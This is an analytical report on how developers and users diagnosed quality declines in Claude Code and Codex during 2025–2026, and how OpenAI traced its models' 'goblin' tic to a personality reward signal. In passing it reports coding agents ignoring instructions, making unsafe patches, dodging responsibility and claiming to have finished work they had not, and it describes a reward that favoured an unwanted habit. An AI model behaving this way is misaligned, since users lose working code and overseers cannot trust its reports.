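Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had traced a similar wave of complaints entirely to its serving stack. Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. At first Anthropic couldn't tell these reports apart from the usual variation in feedback, and it didn't start investigating until late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in time.

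From 5 August, Anthropic's routing software sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming context window of a million tokens. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary short requests, for reasons Anthropic doesn't explain. At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, greatly increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

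About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A small share of misrouted requests can affect this many users because each person sends a lot of requests. If 1% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 36 has about a 30% chance of being affected. In practice the errors were more concentrated, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. One programmer could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague using the same model noticed none.

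On 25 August Anthropic introduced a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens the software should almost never have picked, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for eight. Anthropic says only that a "small subset" of users might have seen the stray characters.

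The remaining bug also came from code that Anthropic deployed on TPU servers in late August, but it had a longer history. The software discards the least likely tokens before it picks one, to avoid nonsense. In December 2024 Anthropic had noticed that it sometimes discarded the most likely token instead when the setting that controls randomness was at zero. This happened because the model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit number format, while the compiler (which translates code into instructions for the chip) carried out some steps in a more precise 32-bit format.

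As a simplified example of how this can go wrong, suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012. In the 16-bit format, the nearest available value is about 0.4004. If one step sets a cut-off at the precise value and another compares the rounded value with it, the token falls below the cut-off and is discarded.

Anthropic first deployed a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a separate bug in a fast approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. Whether it failed could depend on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time.

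Anthropic confirmed the bug on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change on that model too. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests, has engineers try the model, and releases changes to a small group first. None of this caught the bugs, partly, Anthropic says, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bad token may not change the benchmark score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Because the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, the reports did not seem to have a common cause. Anthropic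 did not immediately connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change.

Ordinary benchmarks were unlikely to detect the routing bug in its early weeks. Even if every misrouted task had failed, a success rate of 70% would have fallen by less than 0.6 points. By the calculation used earlier for the 3-point drop, detecting such a small drop would take about 105,000 tasks on each side of the comparison. During the worst hour, a few hundred might have been enough, provided the test requests were routed in the same way as users' requests. Anthropic has since decided to run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors of this kind, which suggests that its earlier tests did not catch them.

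A test designed for a particular symptom can be far more sensitive. A correct model almost never puts Thai characters in the middle of an English answer, so even one occurrence is evidence of a fault. If a fault affects one response in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 responses has a 95% chance of including at least one affected response. Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. Such tests only catch symptoms that someone has already thought of, and user reports are a good source of symptoms to test for.

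A search that stops once a real fault is fixed can miss others, as Anthropic's public log also shows. In a 9 September update to *Model output quality* (2025), the company reported that it had fixed two bugs and was still monitoring for problems. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models, and the postmortem of 17 September described three bugs.

### How a server fault can look like a different model

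A model writes one token at a time and predicts each token from the text so far. If the serving stack inserts a wrong token, the model continues from it, often fluently. The user may then see a whole sentence in another language, or a plan that follows sensibly from a mistaken first step. Developers can't tell from such an answer alone whether the serving stack or worse training caused it.

Developers can feed the text before the first odd token to the same weights on a trusted system and recalculate that token's probability. Anthropic made a similar comparison for one operation, which gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. If the odd token is very unlikely on the trusted system, the serving stack probably produced it. If it is likely, the weights become a more likely cause, but the earlier text needs checking too. In the Codex case, the sampling bug had already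 produced an abnormal sequence, so the model may well have given Korean a high probability as the continuation. A developer who looked only at the point where the language changed could have blamed training for a software bug.

Routing can also give users a different model without notice. In February 2026, a user of GPT-5.3-Codex wrote in *Ask HN* (2026) that it had suddenly become slower and felt different. After switching on Codex's detailed logs, the user found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The likely explanation is a safety measure described in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The company was rerouting some requests and was still adding messages to notify users. The user was therefore getting different weights, although nobody had retrained a model. Checking the model's name in the log takes a minute, but it relies on the server reporting the name correctly.

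Without such a log, users who swap models can't be sure whether the model itself caused the fault. In *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches* (2026), a user switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, kept the project and workflow the same, and found that Codex followed instructions again. This makes it unlikely that the project alone was at fault. But the two models may run on different servers and with different prompts, and the user acknowledged that a regression, a routing problem or a change in the model could each explain the misbehaviour.

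Outsiders also depend on how much a developer chooses to publish. In May 2026 OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.5 was "performing worse for some users", according to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status log. Editor J, in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, quotes Sottiaux as saying the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" the decline in Codex, and notes that OpenAI never said what they were. Users could tell that something had gone wrong and was over within days, but not which layer was responsible.

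### What elimination leaves open

A test that finds no fault in a layer rules out faults only under the conditions it covered. While OpenAI was finding equal performance across versions of Codex, one of those versions had introduced a serious fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the GitHub user johnzfitch, traces it to a security measure that first shipped on 1 October 2025, in version 0.43. When Codex started, the measure deleted certain settings that tell other programs where to find shared libraries. On some computers, programs that Codex launched could then no longer find the fast libraries for mathematics or graphics processors, and used slow substitutes without warning. In one benchmark, a calculation took 2.7 seconds instead of 0.24.

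The user reported the cause on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In its release notes, OpenAI confirmed that the fault had made some work more than ten times slower, and thanked johnzfitch for the investigation. OpenAI wrote in a note attached to the fix that it had added the measure as a precaution, not in response to a known security problem. The fault can't explain complaints from mid-September, and it affected only certain setups. But OpenAI's evaluations didn't reveal it, even though they compared versions from before and after the change, presumably because the test tasks or machines didn't depend on those libraries.

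If the checks find nothing, training becomes a more likely explanation but not a proven one. Suppose a developer initially thinks a fault has a 20% chance of coming from training and an 80% chance of coming from software, and the checks would catch four in five software faults. If they find nothing, the chance of an undetected software fault is 80% × 20% = 16%, compared with 20% for training, so the probability of a training cause rises to only 20 / 36, or about 56%. Even if the checks would catch 95% of software faults, it rises to 83%. In practice, developers don't know these percentages, and checks can't cover a layer that nobody has thought of.

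This is harder when parts of the software interact. Anthropic's workaround and its faulty approximate method had run together, with no apparent harm, until the company removed the workaround in a rewrite. Testing the new code against the old would have pointed to the rewrite, and restoring the old code would have stopped the symptom, but the rewrite had corrected a real error. Making several changes at about the same time also makes the cause harder to find. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in *GPT-5.5 Lands, DeepSeek V4 Undercuts Everyone & Claude Code Ships a Post-Mortem* (2026), said of the company's investigation of Claude Code in April 2026 that "there were many confounders".

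Even when the evidence points to the weights, ruling out other causes can't show which stage of training is responsible, or whether training introduced the fault at all. The model might be deleting and recreating files because some reward favoured finishing the edit by any means, or because its training included few failed patches and it never learned a better response. OpenAI says it designed GPT-5-Codex to be persistent, which is a more direct clue to the cause of the growing timeouts. But Tibo doesn't name a reward signal or dataset that produced the habit, or describe a comparison with a model trained without that aim.

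## How well did users diagnose the decline of Claude Code in 2026?

A coding agent leaves a detailed log of its work on the user's computer, so users can study its behaviour even though they can't inspect its servers or weights. In spring 2026 two programmers used such logs to argue that Claude Code had become careless because it was thinking less. Anthropic published its own findings three weeks later. Judged against those findings, the programmers had noticed a real change and got part of the cause right, but most of the decline they measured came before the earliest fault Anthropic described.

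On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed issue #42796 on Claude Code's tracker. She called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates" in the issue's title, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports her complaints that Claude ignored instructions, contradicted requests and claimed to have finished work it hadn't.

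News coverage usually credited Laurenzo with the long analysis in the issue, but the logs belonged to her collaborator Ben Vanik. Vanik also published the analysis separately, as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it from his records of 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April. These contained 234,760 tool calls, such as reading or editing a file, and 17,871 blocks of "thinking", the reasoning Claude writes out before it answers or acts. According to TechRadar, Laurenzo said every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences, but the analysis covers only Vanik's logs.

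### What the logs showed

The simplest measure is the number of files Claude read for each edit it made. A careful programmer looks at the file, its tests and the code that depends on it before changing anything, so a low ratio suggests hasty work. The analysis also counted edits to files Claude hadn't recently read and the times Vanik interrupted Claude.

| Period | Reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read | Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
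|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February – 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 – 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

Thinking also became shorter. The median block had an estimated 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. From 5 March Claude Code gradually stopped showing the thinking, and from 12 March the logs contained none of it. But Anthropic's software still attached a string of characters, called a "signature", to each block. In 7,146 blocks with visible text, the length of the signature correlated with the length of the text at 0.971 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). The analysis used the signatures to estimate that the hidden blocks had about 600 characters.

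Vanik had also written a stop hook, a script that runs whenever Claude is about to stop working. The script searches Claude's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" or "known limitation". If it finds one, it sends Claude an instruction to continue. According to the analysis, this happened 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before then.

The analysis concludes that Claude could no longer think enough to plan its work, so it took whatever action required the least effort, such as editing without reading or stopping early. It claims that the decline "correlates precisely" with the hiding of Claude's thinking, and suggests that Anthropic was rationing thinking when its servers were busy.

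### How reliable the figures are

The counts don't depend on Claude knowing why it behaves as it does, because anyone with the logs could check them with a script. The explanations treat almost every measure as a consequence of shallow thinking, but Claude writes in a closing note that it cannot tell from the inside whether it is thinking deeply.

Some of the counts have problems too. The stop-hook total of 173 doesn't match the breakdown by category, which adds up to 149, or the one by date, which adds up to 176. The hook's count of zero before March is more misleading, because the hook couldn't have caught anything before Vanik wrote it. He added each phrase after a particular incident, and he doesn't say whether anyone searched the older logs for the same phrases. The analysis also counts six occasions before 8 March when Vanik had to correct Claude for dodging responsibility, and 13 afterwards.

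The good period also has much less data. Claude made 72 edits without a recent read in that period, and if these were 6.2% of the total, it made only about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 from 8 to 23 March. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in reads per edit, but the edits in the good period may come from a handful of tasks, and some tasks need far more reading than others.

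Vanik's way of working also changed, although Laurenzo described "a very consistent, high complexity work environment". Vanik said he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February, then five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. By then 26% of requests came from subagents, which are copies of the agent that carry out part of a job. If a subagent reads the files and the main agent edits them, the edit may be counted as made without a recent read, even though the work was careful. A programmer who suddenly has to supervise ten agents may also interrupt them more and lose patience sooner.

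The most striking cost figure, an 80-fold rise in requests to the model between February and March, is probably an artefact of many February requests missing from the cost table. That table lists fewer than 1,600 requests for January and February together, but the other tables imply around 16,000 tool calls by 12 February. That would be at least ten tool calls per request, compared with about two over the whole period.

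The evidence for rationing is weaker still. After Anthropic hid the thinking, the median thinking block was 18% shorter outside working hours, the opposite of what users expected. The analysis instead cites greater variation between hours, but this depends on the two hours with the highest medians, 1 a.m. with just 13 blocks and 6 a.m. with 50. The ratio between the highest and lowest hourly medians rose from 2.6 to 8.8 with those hours included, and is still 2.6 without them.

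### What hiding the thinking could explain

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on 6 April and copied his answer to the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He said that hiding the thinking changed only the display and that Claude still thought as before. Claude Code no longer stored the text on the user's computer, so a model analysing the logs might wrongly conclude that there had been no thinking. He added that skipping the summaries users used to see made responses faster.

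This is a confounder for the measure of thinking after 5 March, because the estimate then depended increasingly on signatures alone and on the assumption that their relationship to the text hadn't changed. But it can't explain the earlier fall from 2,200 to 720 characters, because the thinking was fully visible until 4 March. It also shouldn't affect reads per edit, since the logs recorded tool calls whether or not the user could see the thinking.

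Hiding the thinking may still have affected the work indirectly. A user who replied to Cherny used to read the thinking and stop Claude when it was heading in the wrong direction. Without that warning, the same model could get further into a mistake before anyone noticed.

The display change is also unlikely to be the cause because it came too late. Reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and 3.8 of that 4.6 drop had happened by the middle period, when nearly all the thinking was still visible. The analysis's own table therefore contradicts its claim that the two changes coincided precisely.

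For the earlier drop, Cherny named two changes that would have affected how long Claude thought. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to think instead of giving it a fixed budget. On 3 March (4 March according to Anthropic's later account), Claude Code lowered its default effort from high to medium. He said that Anthropic had evaluated both changes carefully and announced the lower effort in a dialog box, and that users could reverse either change.

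His reply therefore supported an important part of the diagnosis, but it didn't confirm the size of the drop. The analysis measured the median block length, which can fall without the model thinking less overall if it thinks in many short bursts. Since users had been seeing summaries, a change in how Anthropic wrote them could also have shortened the visible text.

A user on Hacker News sent Cherny five sessions that had gone wrong, and in a later post he reported that all of them had used high effort. Claude had done no thinking in the turns where it made things up, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allocating too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested switching it off while his team investigated.

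The five sessions were chosen because they had failed, so they can't show how common this was. The turns may also have differed in other ways, for example if Claude skipped thinking on questions that looked easy. Users who switched adaptive thinking off disagreed about whether it helped. One said it made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the sessions kept getting poor results and concluded that this wasn't the answer.

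### The three changes Anthropic identified

Anthropic's 23 April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. It said the API and the servers running the model were unaffected, unlike in the previous summer, when the bugs were in the servers.

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort because, at high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but much faster responses on most tasks. Users then complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and called it "the wrong tradeoff".

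A caching bug shipped on 26 March. Claude Code normally sends the model the whole conversation with each request, including the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model can see why it made each change. Anthropic's servers temporarily keep a processed copy of the conversation (a cache) so that the next request needs less processing. After a long pause the copy is gone, and the servers have to process the whole conversation again. Cherny gave the example of a 900,000-token session in which a single message after an hour's break could use up a large part of a user's allowance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

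Anthropic wanted to reduce this cost by removing old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. But a bug made Claude Code remove it on every later turn too, keeping only the most recent block. Claude could still see what it had done, but steadily lost the record of why. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The removals also stopped requests from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users used up their allowances faster than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

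The remaining change was a length limit in the system prompt, which Anthropic introduced on 16 April with Opus 4.7. The new model was wordy, so Anthropic instructed it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

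Anthropic doesn't name this evaluation, give its size, or say whether the 3% drop is relative or in percentage points. A developer that runs many evaluations may well see a drop in one of them by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed the same drop, although a quirk of the test tasks could affect both in the same way.

### Why it looked like one long decline

The changes had different dates and affected different people. For a user who installed every update promptly, the schedule was roughly this:

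| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Caching bug | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 – 25 March | yes | no | no |
| 26 March – 6 April | yes | yes | no |
| 7 – 9 April | no | yes | no |
| 10 – 15 April | no | no | no |
| 16 – 20 April | no | no | yes |

A user who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Another user, on the default setting, who returned to a session after a long break on 30 March would have had a model that thought less and also forgot its earlier reasoning. Together, such complaints seem to describe one broad decline that comes and goes unpredictably, and no test of just one change would have reproduced them all.

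The schedule also helps explain some apparent contradictions. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote in mid-April that Claude Code had been sloppy for two weeks even at maximum effort. The default effort couldn't have caused this, but the caching bug was active for most of that time and could have affected him if he returned to idle sessions.

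Complaints continued between 10 and 15 April, when none of the three changes was active in the latest version. Some people may have been running an older version or describing earlier problems. Publicity probably contributed too, since Laurenzo's issue spread widely on X from 11 April, according to VentureBeat. One viral post at the time claimed that Opus 4.6's hallucinations had risen by 98%. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) reports that critics found the post compared tests of different sizes, and that results on the tasks they shared had hardly changed. Vanik's logs were far better evidence, because they recorded what one person's agent did day after day.

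### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic had measured a small loss of quality from the change to the default effort and accepted it, so InfoQ isn't quite right that the company's evaluations and internal use caught none of the three problems. In this case, Anthropic misjudged what users wanted. An evaluation can measure how much a faster setting reduces quality, but not whether users will think the speed is worth it.

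The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own use of Claude Code. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and there is no reason for an ordinary evaluation to include a pause that long. An experiment that ran only inside Anthropic helped to hide the bug, as did a change in how Claude Code displayed thinking. The display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the version that customers had. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

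Anthropic doesn't say whether this was the same display change that removed the thinking from Vanik's logs. If it was, hiding the thinking had the side effect of protecting users from the caching bug, and the bug affected few of Vanik's command-line sessions.

The length limit passed several weeks of testing because the evaluations were too narrow to show the drop in performance. A drop this small can take thousands of tasks to detect, and even a test of that size would miss it if the tasks didn't depend on what the model writes between tool calls.

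Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It will continue to remove prompt lines one at a time to measure their effect, and will limit changes meant for one model to that model. It will also give changes that could reduce intelligence a longer trial period and release them gradually.

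Anthropic also plans to improve its automated code reviewer. When the company gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code together with the related repositories, the model found the caching bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. But this is only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code, and developers may ignore a reviewer that raises them often.

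### What the users got right

| Claim by Laurenzo or Vanik | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Claude did less research before editing | Clear in Vanik's logs, though his work also changed |
| Claude was thinking less | Likely. Cherny named two changes that would have affected it, but nobody has confirmed the size of the drop |
| The decline began in February | Clear in the logs, but not covered by the postmortem |
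| The decline coincided with the hiding of the thinking | Wrong. About four fifths of the fall in reads per edit came earlier |
| Less thinking caused the careless edits | Plausible, but the analysis did not test it |
| Anthropic rationed thinking when servers were busy | Not supported by the hourly figures |

The dates don't support InfoQ's conclusion that the symptoms in the issue align closely with the three causes in the postmortem. Vanik's data end on 1 April, 15 days before the length limit was introduced. The caching bug was present only during the last week of the data. The lower default effort began on 4 March, but reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February.

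Even the effort setting may not explain the decline. In the Hacker News thread where Cherny replied, Vanik wrote that Claude was thinking at about a tenth of its former depth with effort at maximum and adaptive thinking switched off. His own estimates suggest the figure was just over a quarter, and he doesn't say when he chose these settings. If he had used them throughout, neither of the changes Cherny named would explain what happened in his main sessions. Subagents might still have been affected, because another user in the thread said that the effort setting doesn't control them. According to vibecodehq, Laurenzo also said that no combination of effort settings had stopped Claude from tending to take the easiest path.

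Adaptive thinking is the best-documented possible cause of the February decline. It started at about the right time, and Cherny's five sessions suggest how it could do harm. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't mention it or give the outcome of his investigation. Adaptive thinking can't explain the first fall in reads per edit, from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the following week, because it wasn't yet the default. But the January figure probably comes from very few edits, since the average for the whole period was 6.6, so this fall may only reflect a change of task.

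Another possible cause is the new model, Opus 4.6, which arrived in Claude Code in February. Anthropic trained it differently from its predecessor in ways that outsiders can't see. The analysis doesn't separate the sessions by model, so it can't distinguish a change in thinking from a change in weights. A user in the same Hacker News thread thought that Opus avoided problems it understood, and blamed training that rewarded it for finishing quickly. Laurenzo thought that "the raw model is still capable" of the earlier quality, which would suggest that the cause was the software around it. Neither had compared the two models under the same conditions.

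Two other users noticed the decline outside Claude Code. One had been using Claude through GitHub's Copilot. The other had been using an independent harness that had changed little since December, and concluded that the harness couldn't be to blame. This is the right kind of comparison, and if these users are correct, something beyond Anthropic's three changes was wrong. But they gave only impressions, at a time when many people were already saying that Claude had got worse.

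A user could have narrowed this down considerably by rerunning a few dozen tasks from January, with the code restored to its state at the time, on both Opus 4.6 and its predecessor in the same version of Claude Code. Running Opus 4.6 with and without adaptive thinking would then have tested the causal claim in the issue. Laurenzo told Anthropic that she could reproduce the bad behaviour with the same prompts, so she may have had suitable tasks. Vanik's logs instead cover a single sequence of work, during which the model, the settings, the projects and the number of agents all changed within about five weeks.

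### The dispute over Anthropic's motives

Many users felt that Anthropic had dismissed them. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that users complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic closed the issue while people were still reporting problems, and Cherny described the newly found fault with adaptive thinking on Hacker News, where many people following the issue wouldn't see it. According to vibecodehq, when someone asked whether any other internal change could have caused the decline, Cherny replied that he knew of none. If this was part of the same exchange in early April, the caching bug was already active, but Anthropic may not have discovered it yet.

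A developer might reasonably be slow to believe such reports. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. Anthropic says it began investigating in early March but couldn't at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback or reproduce the problems in its own tests. Still, an engineering executive pointed out to LeadDev that the postmortem came about seven weeks after the first change.

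Anthropic writes in the postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models. Many users suspected that it was saving scarce computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but denied that the change in effort had anything to do with this or with its larger new model, Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). A commenter quoted by InfoQ doubted that Anthropic had removed old reasoning to reduce delays, and suspected that it wanted to cut costs. The postmortem gives both reduced delays and lower costs for users as reasons. Shorter thinking and smaller requests also save Anthropic money, so outsiders cannot easily separate the motives.

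Part of the disagreement is about what counts as degrading a model. Anthropic knowingly chose a default that gave slightly worse answers, but it didn't change the weights, it told users in a dialog box, and it let them change the setting back. Users who had clicked past the dialog still experienced the change as the product getting worse.

Some users still doubt that the matter is settled. One wrote on Reddit that the system prompt still contained the instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them, and that a script to counteract them improved the results. InfoQ takes this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script also targeted other suspected faults, so the improvement can't show that brevity was to blame. Others complained that Claude Code passed more work to Haiku, a cheaper model, than they expected. Users could see this only in detailed logs.

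Anthropic could show how much Claude's thinking had dropped without revealing the thinking itself. Vanik's analysis included a request that Anthropic report the number of thinking tokens with each response. Users could then check whether Claude was thinking less, but Anthropic didn't promise to report these counts in its postmortem.

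## How did OpenAI trace its models' talk of goblins to a reward signal?

In the Codex and Claude Code investigations, the developers mostly found faults in the software around the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) instead blames training. It describes how OpenAI's models had started using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors, and traces the habit to a reward signal meant to give ChatGPT a nerdy personality. The evidence is unusually direct because OpenAI examined its own training runs. But nobody outside the company seems to have checked it, and OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model with only the suspected reward removed.

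### From a complaint about tone to a word count

Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that users reported, such as "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". One such phrase is harmless, and someone rating a single answer might well like it. It becomes tiresome only when repeated across many answers, and a reward signal that scores each answer separately doesn't reflect that repetition. According to OpenAI, the habit developed without the falling evaluation score or sudden jump in a training metric that usually reveals a fault.

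After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for the check to include those words. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

The researcher named these words before anyone counted them, which makes a chance finding less likely. But OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were. A rise from 4 mentions per million answers to 11 would also be 175%, and few users would notice it. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time, and says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1.

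Counting mentions of goblins is also a rather indirect way to investigate overfamiliarity. A script can count a word in millions of answers, but somebody has to judge whether an answer is too familiar. The rest of OpenAI's account covers only the goblins, so it isn't clear whether the same reward had made the model overfamiliar, which was the original complaint.

### Who was getting the goblins

With GPT-5.4, both OpenAI and its users noticed a larger increase. OpenAI analysed ChatGPT's traffic again and found that creature words were especially common among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. OpenAI reports that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives its rate relative to the average:

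Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.342

Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as elsewhere. For example, if 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions, the 2,500 Nerdy responses would have 200, or 80 per thousand responses, and the other 97,500 would have 100, or about 1 per thousand. The real rates could be much higher or lower, since OpenAI published only the shares.

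OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. If goblins had become fashionable everywhere, the Nerdy personality would have had about 2.5% of the mentions, so its actual share does rule out an evenly spread trend. The blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, calls this argument "reasonable but not enough", because internet culture could still have supplied the vocabulary. People who choose the Nerdy personality may also talk more about fantasy games, which would explain some of the goblin mentions.

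The concentration also doesn't show that training was responsible, because the system prompt could have caused it instead. The Nerdy prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". A model with no tendency to mention goblins might still mention them under those instructions.

Comparing two models under the same personality is a better way to separate the prompt from training. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives figures for how mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

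| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | 39.8 |
| Quirky | +737% | 8.4 |
| Friendly | +265% | 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | 1.6 |
| Efficient, Professional | fell | below 1 |

These figures suggest that mentions with GPT-5.2 were roughly 3 times as frequent under the Nerdy prompt as elsewhere (78 × 1.64 / 39.8 ≈ 3). This estimate assumes that the figures are rates per response, that the ratio of 78 describes GPT-5.4, and that nearly everyone who hadn't chosen Nerdy used the Default personality. It would be somewhat higher if many users had chosen Quirky or Friendly.

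The Nerdy personality was associated with perhaps three to five times as many mentions of goblins on GPT-5.2 and 78 times as many on GPT-5.4. OpenAI doesn't mention rewriting the personality's prompt in between. If the prompt stayed the same, it was bringing out a tendency that GPT-5.4 had and GPT-5.2 mostly lacked, which suggests the tendency came from GPT-5.4's training.

### Comparing rewards on the same task

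OpenAI suspected the part of its training that teaches a model to follow personality instructions. It used Codex to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not, and looked at how the reward signals had scored them. OpenAI says the signal it had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality "stood out immediately". In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, this signal tended to give higher scores to the rollouts that contained these words.

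Matching by task matters because outputs for some tasks both mention goblins more often and score higher. Suppose a reward signal gives every story 0.8 and every explanation of a software bug 0.5, whether or not it mentions a goblin. If there are equal numbers of each, and a fifth of the stories but none of the explanations mention a goblin, the outputs with goblins average 0.8 and those without average 0.63. The signal would appear to reward goblins when it only rewards stories more than explanations. Comparing stories only with other stories removes the difference, because they all score 0.8.

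Of two answers to the same task, the one with the goblin may also be funnier or use more metaphors in general, and the reward may have favoured those qualities. A developer could test this by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again, but OpenAI doesn't describe doing so.

Whether the reward was for goblins themselves or for playfulness hardly matters for explaining why the word spread, because reinforcement learning also strengthens words that merely accompany whatever was rewarded. It matters more for the fix, because if the reward was for playfulness, a replacement reward for playfulness could well promote a different tic.

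The 76.2% figure measures how often the reward favoured creature words, but not by how much. A dataset counts the same whether mentioning a goblin added a hundredth of a point or a whole point. Even a tiny advantage can have a large effect, because training applies it repeatedly. If each update raised the odds of a goblin by 1%, 370 updates would multiply them by about 40, close to the increase PC Gamer reports for Nerdy. But a large advantage would do little if the model almost never wrote the word, because this kind of training can only strengthen what already appears in the rollouts.

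OpenAI also doesn't give the number of datasets, but it takes at least 21 to produce 76.2%, with 16 of them positive. If each dataset were equally likely to come out positive or negative, 16 or more out of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. That would be fairly convincing for a single signal chosen in advance, but OpenAI was looking for whichever signal stood out. Under the same assumption, there is about a 24% chance that at least one of 20 unrelated signals would do this well.

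Luck is a weak explanation even with 21 datasets, because the signal that stood out belonged to the personality where talk of goblins was already concentrated, and OpenAI had suspected personality training before it ran the audit. With a few hundred datasets, luck would not be a serious explanation.

### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI had applied the reward only in the Nerdy condition, so the audit didn't explain why other users were getting goblins too. OpenAI then tracked how often creature words appeared during training in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. The rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if mentions rose fivefold with the prompt, from 1% of samples to 5%, they would also have risen about fivefold without it, from 0.02% to 0.1%.

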